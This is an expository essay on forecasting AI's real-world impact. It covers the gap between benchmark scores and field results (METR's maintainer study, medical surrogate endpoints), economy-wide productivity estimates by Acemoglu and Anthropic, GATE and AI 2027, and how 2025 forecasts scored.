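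METR's 95 issues came from the three projects whose maintainers took part, so they were not a random sample of the benchmark. The models' pass rates on them were close to those on the full benchmark, which suggests that the issues were about as difficult as the rest, but not that the gap would be similar in other projects. On the adjusted scale, the gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Including the nine projects that METR didn't cover could easily have moved the average by several points.

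### Projecting the gap to a higher score

Nobody can check the work of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a forecaster has to assume how the gap will change as scores rise. The table illustrates this for a hypothetical future test score of 90%, using METR's scale adjusted for how often maintainers accept changes written by humans.

| Assumption | Calculation | Forecast acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The gap stays at 24 points | 90 − 24 | 66% |
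| Maintainers accept half of what passes | 90 × 0.5 | 45% |
| The gap widens for a year, by METR's 9.6 points | 90 − 33.6 | 56% |
| The odds of acceptance stay at 0.37 times the odds of passing | 9 × 0.37 = 3.3 to 1 | 77% |

The last row is a constant gap in log-odds, a common choice for percentages because it keeps results between 0% and 100%.

It is hard to tell from METR's data which of these assumptions is right. A constant gap of 24 points and a halving give the same answer at a score of 48%, and the average model in the study scored about 58%. At 90%, they differ by 21 points. That choice matters much more than the sampling error in the gap, since METR's standard error of 2.7 points moves the 66% by only about 5 points in either direction. Rounding the acceptance rate to half also makes a difference. METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted about 58% of what passed, which would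 raise the second forecast from 45% to 52%. The widening of the gap is also poorly measured, and its standard error of 5.5 points a year could move the 56% by about 11 points either way.

If the correction were a permanent halving of the test score, a code change that passes the tests would be no more likely to be acceptable when it came from a much better model. METR's data are some evidence against this, since most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. A widening gap between test scores and field results is more plausible if developers are optimising for the tests.

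A forecaster who can't decide among the forms should give each one a weight. With weights of 40% on the constant gap, 30% on the halving and 30% on the widening, the central forecast is about 57%. Disagreement among the forms adds a standard deviation of about 9 points, more than three times METR's standard error. To get a full interval, the forecaster can repeatedly draw a form at random according to the weights, draw its numbers from their estimated ranges, add a random error for the individual model, and then take the range that contains most of the results.

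### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. Testing whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or cheaper result that they expect will predict the outcome patients care about.

A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands in for gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors hoped that suppressing premature heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 755 such patients received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients taking them were more likely to die. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts their risk of death at 2.5 times that of the placebo group, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The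 researchers stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions that a surrogate should meet. The table applies these conditions, as given in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials*, to a coding benchmark, with a new model as the treatment.

| Prentice's criterion | Equivalent for a coding benchmark |
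|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | Switching to the new model changes how much code maintainers accept |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | Switching changes the test score |
| The surrogate predicts the true outcome | Models with higher scores have more code accepted |
| Once the surrogate is known, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome | Models with the same score have the same amount accepted |

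Benchmarks often meet the first three criteria. The last is much harder to meet, and the count of extra beats failed it because the heart drugs affected survival in ways the count did not capture. Coding benchmarks probably fail it too. In METR's study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests about equally often, but maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. Contamination also violates this criterion, since it raises a model's score without making its work more useful.

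Even a benchmark that met all four criteria would not show how large the field gain is. *Informed decision‐making* explains that Prentice wanted a test for any effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Such a test can show that a new model helps, but a forecaster also needs to know how much it helps.

The surrogate index, developed by Athey and co-authors, does estimate the size. Researchers first use historical data to predict the long-term outcome from several early measurements. They then run a short experiment, calculate the predicted long-term outcome for each participant, and compare the average prediction in the treated and untreated groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

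- The treated and untreated groups are comparable, as they are after random assignment.
- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements.
- The early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the historical data as in the experiment.

Using several measurements makes the second assumption easier to defend. A software firm could combine test passes, reviewers' ratings, time spent on corrections and the number of changes reversed in the first week to predict how much of the code will still be in use a year later. A model that exploits flaws in one of these measures may not do as well on the others.

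The index has worked in some businesses. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied past experiments at Netflix and concluded that the index was accurate enough that the benefit of faster testing outweighed the loss of reliability. These companies had large amounts of historical data on the early measurements and the outcome, which AI forecasters mostly lack.

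Schultzberg applies a related idea to companies that update AI products. The approach treats each update like a separate medical trial and tests whether updates that raise the test score more also help users more. This relationship can fail across experiments even when Prentice's criteria hold within every one, and the reverse is also possible. Schultzberg tried the approach on 183 pairs of news headlines. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the change in its rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the change in clicks. Clarity and clicks are different goals, so this is hardly a fair test of AI judges, but it shows that a precisely measured score can be nearly useless for predicting a particular outcome.

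A biased judge can reverse the sign of a measured effect. In another of Schultzberg's examples, an update raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, so the measured score falls by 0.25 points. Testing on more tasks would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

### Carrying a result to a new setting

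A link between test scores and field results that holds for open-source maintainers may not hold inside a bank. Transportability is the study of when a result from one setting holds in another. A difference between test and field matters if it changes the field result expected at a given score, and a forecaster needs to measure every such difference that could be large. For example, if the bank's reviewers are stricter than METR's maintainers, they will accept less code at the same test score. The bank could measure this by asking its reviewers to judge a sample of the changes that METR's maintainers judged.

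Sometimes the benchmark and the field differ only in their mix of tasks. If the acceptance rate for each type of task is the same in both, the forecaster can reweight the rates to match the field's mix, as in the earlier example of a firm whose work includes more design than the benchmark. Other differences require new field data.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell them apart. It reanalyses Bean and colleagues' trial of medical advice for the British public, changing one condition at a time.

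| Condition | Correct conditions named | Data needed to measure the change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write complete cases, and the model answers once | 95% | Benchmark only |
| Patients write the questions | 83% | A sample of patients' questions |
| Patients and model exchange several messages | 64% | Real conversations |
| Patients give the final answer | 34% | A trial that records patients' decisions |

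A better benchmark could have predicted the fall to 64% by including patients' own questions and longer conversations. Researchers could find the remaining 30-point drop only by observing what people did with the advice. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, and the figures come from a single trial of 2024 models, so they are not suitable as standard discounts.

The choice of outcome can matter just as much. Raman and colleagues also discuss a study in which health workers preferred notes written with AI help but got no better at deciding which patients needed tests. A link between test scores and workers' approval would not have helped predict better care.

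Field results can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the heart trial's findings to patients with different conditions. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes 236 flecainide patients whose irregular heartbeats began in a different part of the heart. Their six-year survival did not differ significantly from that of 154 patients at a research clinic. The comparison is small and not randomised, so it can't prove that the drug was safe for them, but it shows no sign of the large increase in deaths seen in the trial. Applying METR's early-2025 slowdown to beginners using late-2026 tools would be the same mistake.

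### When new models differ from old ones

The main objection is that a link estimated on old models may fail for new ones. A new model may make different kinds of mistakes, or people may use it for different work. Schultzberg says the strongest assumption in his paper is that past and future changes come from the same population. The problem also arises when predicting one benchmark from others. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) can fill in many missing scores from a model's other results, but it is unreliable when no earlier model has a similar pattern of strengths. The Center for AI Safety had the same problem with the AI judge it tuned on older systems.

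The objection holds for any particular set of numbers, including METR's 24 points. But going back to the raw score assumes that the gap has vanished, and there is even less evidence for that. Forecasters have three better responses.

Forecasters can re-estimate the link between test scores and field results for each generation of models. This takes fairly little work, because a random sample of 50 human checks measures an acceptance rate near 35% to within about 13 percentage points either way, and 200 checks measure it to within about 7. That is often precise enough to tell whether an old correction still roughly works.

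When older data are worth keeping, forecasters can give recent results more weight. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the gap was 30 points a year ago, 24 six months ago and 15 now. A simple average gives 23. Halving a result's weight for every six months of age gives about 20, which is closer to the latest figure but still too high if the gap is shrinking. Discounting older results faster would bring the estimate closer to 15, but it would then rely on fewer observations. If the gap moves steadily in one direction, modeling the trend is better than averaging over it.

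Forecasters should also widen their intervals to reflect how far past links between test scores and field results have missed. Suppose links fitted to earlier generations missed the next one by 4, −9 and 12 points. The root-mean-square miss is about 9 points. Combining this with METR's standard error of 2.7 points gives a 95% interval of about 18 points either way, compared with 5 from sampling error alone. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it is based on only three misses.

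All of these responses need new field results, and a firm that trusts its link may stop collecting them. If it merges high-scoring changes automatically and sends only the doubtful ones to reviewers, it won't notice when the high-scoring ones get worse. Schultzberg's solution is to run the full test on a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip it.

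## Turning task savings into an economy-wide forecast

Forecasting growth for a whole economy takes another conversion, from time saved on particular tasks to extra output. Economists often make it with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to tasks, it estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

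TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × cost saving on those tasks

If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 20% cheaper to provide, the economy produces about 0.2% more from the same resources. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which assumes that markets work efficiently and is accurate only for small changes.

### Why two estimates differ sixteenfold

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses this method to forecast AI's effect over ten years. The paper first circulated in 2024, and the MIT economist took its inputs from studies available then:

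- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the average of two experiments that found 14% and 40%.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of those tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

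The TFP gain over the whole decade is then 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the estimate to about 0.53%.

In an Anthropic study, *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) get a far larger figure. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to a US government catalogue of work tasks, then weighted each saving by the time workers spend on the task and by the occupation's share of total wages.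 They calculate that if the whole economy adopted AI within ten years, labour productivity (output per hour) would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by about 1.1%.

Over a decade, that is roughly 11% more TFP, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. The table breaks down the difference. The share of work in the right-hand column is back-calculated by assuming that every task has the average saving.

| Input | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory | Ratio |
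|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Labour saving on that work | 27% | 80%, which enters the formula as 1.61 | 6.0 |
| Labour's share of costs | about 0.53 | about 0.60 | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 11% | about 16 |

Most of the gap comes from the time saving, and the formula accounts for about half of that input. Tamkin and McCrory use the natural logarithm of the speed-up rather than the fraction of time saved. For a 5% saving, the two are almost equal. But an 80% saving makes a task five times faster, and the logarithm of five is 1.61, twice 0.80. Using the logarithm amounts to assuming that people do much more of a task once it becomes fast, and that the extra work is useful. Using 0.80 instead would give an estimate of about 0.9% a year for labour productivity growth.

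The two estimates also have different purposes. Acemoglu tries to predict what firms will do in ten years. Tamkin and McCrory calculate what would happen if everyone adopted late-2025 models and the models never improved, and they say their figure isn't a prediction. A forecaster who quotes 1.8% as the expected effect of AI ignores slow adoption, which would lower the figure, and better models, which would raise it.

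Neither calculation includes faster scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this omission the paper's biggest problem and argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of research came to rely on computing. US TFP has grown by less than 1% a year since the early 2000s, so a doubling could add up to about 10% over a decade, many times Acemoglu's total of 0.66%. The objection shows that his figure is not an upper limit on AI's effect, but it provides no evidence that research will speed up that much.

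### What conversations don't record

Claude's estimate of an 80% time saving is the weakest input in Anthropic's calculation. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable given that Claude saw only each task's title and description. But rank correlation measures how well Claude orders tasks by length, and it would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true time. The test also covered only work done without AI, so it did not check Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with AI.

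A chat log doesn't include the time a user spends on the task after closing the window. Suppose the average user spends 18 minutes with Claude on a 90-minute task, then another 18 minutes checking and correcting the result elsewhere. Counting that extra time lowers the saving from 80% to 60%. The next table shows the effect on the forecast if the same saving applies to every task and nothing else changes.

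| Time saved | Extra labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 80% (Claude's estimate) | 1.8% |
| 60% (with 18 minutes of checking) | 1.0% |
| 40% | 0.6% |
| 14% | 0.2% |

The last two rows use results from randomised trials that Anthropic lists for comparison. Other trials on the list found savings of 56% and 26%, and in at least one, AI made people slower. Many of the trials tested older models, so current models may well save more, but the saving is unlikely to reach 80% after counting the time people spend checking.

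Usage logs can't show whether a conversation replaced any paid work. A question about a medical scan might come from a radiologist, a student or a worried patient. Anthropic raises a similar problem. Its system matches some conversations to a teacher giving a lecture, but it isn't clear that the teacher then spends less time lecturing.

People also choose which tasks to give Claude. In data from the chat service Claude.ai, success falls so slowly with task length that a straight line fitted to the data reaches 50% only at about 19 hours. METR's test put the 50% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two hours. Users can correct Claude as they go, which explains some of the difference, but they probably also avoid tasks they expect it to fail. The success rate on the tasks they choose is therefore a poor guide to how Claude would do on other tasks.

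### Failed tasks and bottlenecks

In January 2026, Anthropic revised its estimate using a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. It multiplied the saving on each task by Claude's success rate, which was about two-thirds on Claude.ai, and allowed for bottlenecks within a job, such as a teacher's hours in the classroom.

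| Correction | Claude.ai, extra growth per year | API, extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks | about 0.9 | about 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The bottleneck row assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in a job. In the formula Anthropic describes, that value gives exactly the same result as Amdahl's law. If tasks could easily replace one another, with an elasticity of 1.5, the uncorrected estimate would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

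The two corrections overlap. On Claude.ai, allowing for failures removes a third of the gain and allowing for bottlenecks removes half, so applying both in full would leave 0.6 points. Anthropic's estimate is 0.8, because the speed of the AI-assisted part matters less once other tasks limit the job.

Multiplying by the success rate is also generous. It treats a failed task as saving nothing, when a failure usually costs time. Suppose a third of 90-minute tasks fail after 18 minutes with Claude and the user then does them by hand. The average time is

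⅔ × 18 + ⅓ × (18 + 90) = 48 minutes

The saving is then 47%, and the forecast without bottlenecks falls to about 0.7 points a year, well below the 1.2 in the table.

The cut-off for rare tasks affects the forecast more than either correction. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in its million conversations. If it had included every task with at least 15 appearances, the forecast would have been about 5 points a year. It chose 200 because this reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the match between the two Claude.ai estimates is not independent confirmation. Claude can at least sometimes help with a task that appears 15 times in a million conversations, but it would be rash to assume that every worker in the country could save 80% of their time on it.

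An estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 points is more defensible than 1.8 for universal use of late-2025 models. That is still a large effect, and it still depends on everyone adopting AI within ten years.

### Why gains arrive late

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how long electricity took to raise factory productivity. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came over the next decade.

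Part of the delay came from how factories used the motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners put the machines wherever the shaft ran, often on several floors. At first, many just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings. Most owners would not tear down a working factory to do this, so they waited until the old one wore out.

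Anthropic makes the same point about its own estimate. Electrification, computing and the internet transformed productivity because firms reorganised production around them, while its calculation counts only the time saved on existing tasks. An estimate based on today's tasks could therefore be too high for the next few years and too low for the long run.

Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day, and it moves five of them to redesigning its processes around AI. Output falls to 95 units a day with the same staff. Two years later the redesign is finished, and all 100 workers produce 115 units a day. Official statistics count a new machine as investment but mostly leave out a new way of working, so they show a 5% fall in productivity followed by a jump. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern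 the productivity J-curve.

Weak early results are consistent with the J-curve, so they don't prove that AI has no effect. But they are also what we would see if it had none, so a forecaster who relies on the J-curve should look for signs of the investment itself, such as staff time spent on retraining and redesign. There is some evidence that individuals learn with experience. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who have used Claude for longer attempt higher-value tasks and succeed more often, though those who had poor results may have stopped using it.

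Adoption also tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join. Suppose universal use would raise labour productivity by 18%, and adoption goes from 10% to 90% over ten years. On a standard S-curve, adoption rises by about 5 percentage points in the first year and about 11 in each of the middle ones. The annual productivity gain would therefore grow from about 0.8 points to 2.0 even if the models did not improve. Projecting the first year's gain over all ten years would miss almost half of the total.

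### What surveys, records and statistics can detect

Surveys of workers find modest savings. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported in February 2025 that Americans who used generative AI at work said it saved them 5.4% of their hours. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%, which Bick and his colleagues estimated would raise productivity by about 1.1%. If that estimate is right, the gain already exceeds Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade. But people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial found, and they may not spend the time they save on more work.

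Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on productivity. This is consistent with the workers' answers, because an executive would hardly notice a 1% gain in a firm whose sales rise or fall by 10% for other reasons.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to administrative records of pay and hours, which don't depend on anyone's impression of AI's effect. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, and their first version ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. The pay and hours results are strong evidence against large early changes in either in Denmark, but weak evidence about output, since people can produce more without being paid more. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024,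 before coding agents became common.

National productivity statistics are too noisy to settle soon which forecast is right. US labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, but single years vary widely. If the typical deviation from the average is 1.5 points, a five-year average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so only an effect above about 1.3 points a year would clearly stand out. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points would be undetectable, and Anthropic's revised estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 probably would be too. Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8 should be detectable if the gain arrived evenly. Even a clear rise wouldn't be proof of AI's effect, because investment booms and recoveries from recession also raise productivity.

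### How GATE joins compute to growth

Hulten's theorem takes the share of affected tasks as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation with three connected parts, is meant to derive that share from investment in AI.

The first part converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into automated work. Larger training runs raise the share of tasks that AI can do, and the compute left for running the models determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task:

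digital workers on a task = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute needed to match one human worker

An AI model can also do a task somewhat beyond its training by using more compute each time, up to a limit. The last part combines human and digital workers with capital to produce output. The economy invests some of that output in more chips and research, so the output gained from automation can fund further automation.

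Epoch AI assumes that tasks are complements, so plentiful work on one cannot fully make up for scarce work on another. The effect of this assumption depends heavily on what happens to workers whose tasks AI takes over. GATE allows two extremes, in which these workers either move immediately to the remaining tasks or never work again. The table illustrates both cases using an invented elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on automated tasks, a labour exponent of 0.6 and no extra capital.

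| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.14 times | 1.31 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 4.0 times | 15.8 times |

At 90% automation, moving workers to the remaining tasks makes output about four times as large. GATE's default setting has everyone move without friction, which Epoch AI calls relatively aggressive.

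Other simplifications make GATE's growth too fast. GATE assumes that a single planner invests for the good of society, with no competing firms or licensing rules, and that training data never run short. It also doesn't distinguish physical tasks from mental ones, although AI has progressed more slowly on physical tasks. But GATE also holds productivity outside AI constant, which lowers growth because AI can't improve medicine or materials through research. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

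Digital bias could enter at the step from effective compute to automated tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the compute required for automation is highly uncertain and that there is little evidence for setting many of the key values. GATE is useful for working out what would follow if a certain amount of compute automated half of all tasks, and for finding which assumptions matter most, but it doesn't provide evidence that this amount of compute would automate those tasks.

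### Whether AI research can outrun the delays

All these estimates assume that the delays of the past will continue in some form. The authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, think AI could shorten them. Their case depends on four claims:

1. AI companies can automate their own research before most other work.
2. Automated research then keeps accelerating.
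3. The resulting systems are also highly skilled outside AI research.
4. Such systems can shorten the delays in factories, hospitals and government.

The claim about automating AI research is the least disputed. Tom Reed, a critic of the fast view, accepts it for the sake of argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Staff at an AI company can try new tools on their own research the day they finish building them.

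Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the pace of research, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

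| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 15.5 years |

The feedback loop speeds up only if r is above 1, and published estimates range from below 1 to above it. If compute is fixed, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would raise that threshold to about 1.8. More efficient software would lower the threshold again by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The loop could plausibly fade or accelerate, so a forecast should allow for both.

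Reed mainly attacks the claim that skill will extend beyond AI research. His argument runs as follows:

- AI systems become good at what they have the chance to practise.
- Code on the internet is the work itself, but for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.
- Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist.
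- Simulations can't fill the gap, because an isolated system has no way to check whether its simulation is right. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until someone offers them a product.
- AI companies will therefore have to put their systems to work across the economy to get the data.

Reed's argument fits much of the evidence on robots and patients, where skill in simulation often failed to carry over to real use. But he overstates how rare useful data are. AI weather models learned from decades of measurements that weather services had already collected, without any practice in real use. Hospitals, insurers and factories also keep records of what they did and what happened, although AI companies would have to get access to them. Reed is also guessing when he doubts that a system could learn quickly on the job. Humans do, and he gives no firm reason why an AI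 system trained on varied research problems couldn't. His argument is strongest for work where nobody has recorded the outcomes and each attempt takes months.

Even a system with the right skills would face delays in practice. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are limits to how fast people, organisations and institutions can adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect the economic effects to take decades. Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, also doubts that research inside AI companies can advance much faster than the rest of the economy, and thinks most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work. But unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects very fast growth once AI has automated most of that work.

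Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that past delays reflect human abilities and incentives, and they point to how quickly America converted its factories in the Second World War. In their scenario, governments create special economic zones where AI systems direct the building of robots and factories. The wartime comparison shows that firms can reorganise much faster than usual when a government insists, but it is weaker evidence about delays that come from waiting for results. Suppose a new drug takes three years in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval. AI that made the laboratory work instant would shorten the process from ten years to seven, and researchers would still have to wait to see which patients recovered. AI might also shorten the trials by choosing better drugs or finding reliable surrogate endpoints.

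Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make forecasters reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both would support the claims about research, but neither would show that hospitals or factories had begun to change faster. To measure that change, a forecaster could track how long new adopters take to report a measurable gain, and whether that time shortens with each generation of models.

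Until such data exist, averaging the two views into one growth rate can mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth and a 20% chance that it will add 10. The average is 2.4 points, which neither side expects. A government planning its budget would do better with the two scenarios and their probabilities.

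## Scoring forecasts and their corrections against what happened

We can already score some one-year forecasts, although it is too early to score forecasts of economic growth in the 2030s. The most useful come from a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, in which 421 participants predicted both AI test scores and real-world results for the end of 2025.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

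The participants seemed especially likely to overrate AI's effect on the world. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly.

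A logarithm puts errors in percentages and errors in dollars on the same scale:

log error = ln(outcome ÷ forecast)

The error is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for one that was too low. It is 0.69 if the outcome is twice the forecast and −0.69 if the outcome is half the forecast.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 |
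| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.08 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 0.19 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 0.28 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.64 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% | −1.16 |

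The five benchmark errors average 0.12 in size and the two real-world errors average 0.90. Real-world results were harder to forecast than benchmark scores, but forecasters overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue. Digital bias would explain the first error, but it can't explain why such enthusiastic forecasters expected only about half the actual revenue.

The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests, because benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how far they can exceed a forecast. Forecasters expected models to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks, but the models failed 18%. Measured on failures, the log error is −0.75, which is larger in magnitude than the error for revenue. The participants' 80% intervals are a useful check because they don't depend on whether we measure successes or failures. Such intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time.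 Between 70% and 87% of them did for the benchmarks, compared with 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. This supports the view that revenue was unusually hard to predict, though one surprising outcome makes many people's intervals miss at once.

About half of the revenue error came from an outdated baseline in the survey. AI Digest told participants that the three companies' revenue stood at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure supplied. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been $21.8 billion, with a log error of 0.33. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many participants had expected it to double or triple.

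Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report had underestimated algorithmic progress, came third in the survey. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She describes these errors as the opposite of the ones people are usually believed to make, which are underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating usefulness.

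The public-concern question was a poor measure of AI's prominence, because people can think about AI a great deal without calling it the country's biggest problem. The numbers are also tiny, since 0.6% of a 1,000-person poll is six people and 2% is twenty. Even so, a forecast that repeated the average from most of 2024, 0.45%, would have had a log error of 0.33 instead of −1.16.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each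 time. Three questions are too few to show much, and the ratings describe what OpenAI thinks its models could do, not harm that has occurred.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that some forecasters disagree mainly about what a high score means. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil could expect similar benchmark scores and still give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart. Neither could then use an accurate benchmark forecast to show that the other's date was wrong.

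### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues included many dated predictions in *AI 2027* so that they could check them later. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

That figure depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The authors instead averaged within each category first, because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. This seems right, because with a plain average, correct predictions about data centre growth would have raised their grade for predicting AI capabilities.

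Their worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The log error is only −0.13, even though the score rose just 2.5 of the expected 13 points. Both their forecast and the survey's 88% were above the roughly 84% that OpenAI's later audit implies a model could fairly reach.

Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a central path from the forecasters' model, but 66% when measured against their published graph, which contained an error. Readers could only have relied on the published graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the forecast, even if 104% is more informative about the model behind it.

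The real-world predictions did better in some respects. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, and the scenario's defenders said in a later exchange on Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The authors also judged that AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, but nobody had measured this directly. They had lowered their estimate of the speedup for early 2025 after METR's first trial found a slowdown, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that it wishes it had better data.

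The authors rated most of their descriptive claims as on schedule, including that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change their users' professions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside assessment, reaches a similar view, citing AI browsers that failed to catch on and disappointing results from a shopping tool that OpenAI tested with Walmart. But it's hard to see how some of the claims could have failed, such as the one that many companies would find ways to fit agents into their work. The prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals was a clearer miss, since the authors now put the lead at two months or less.
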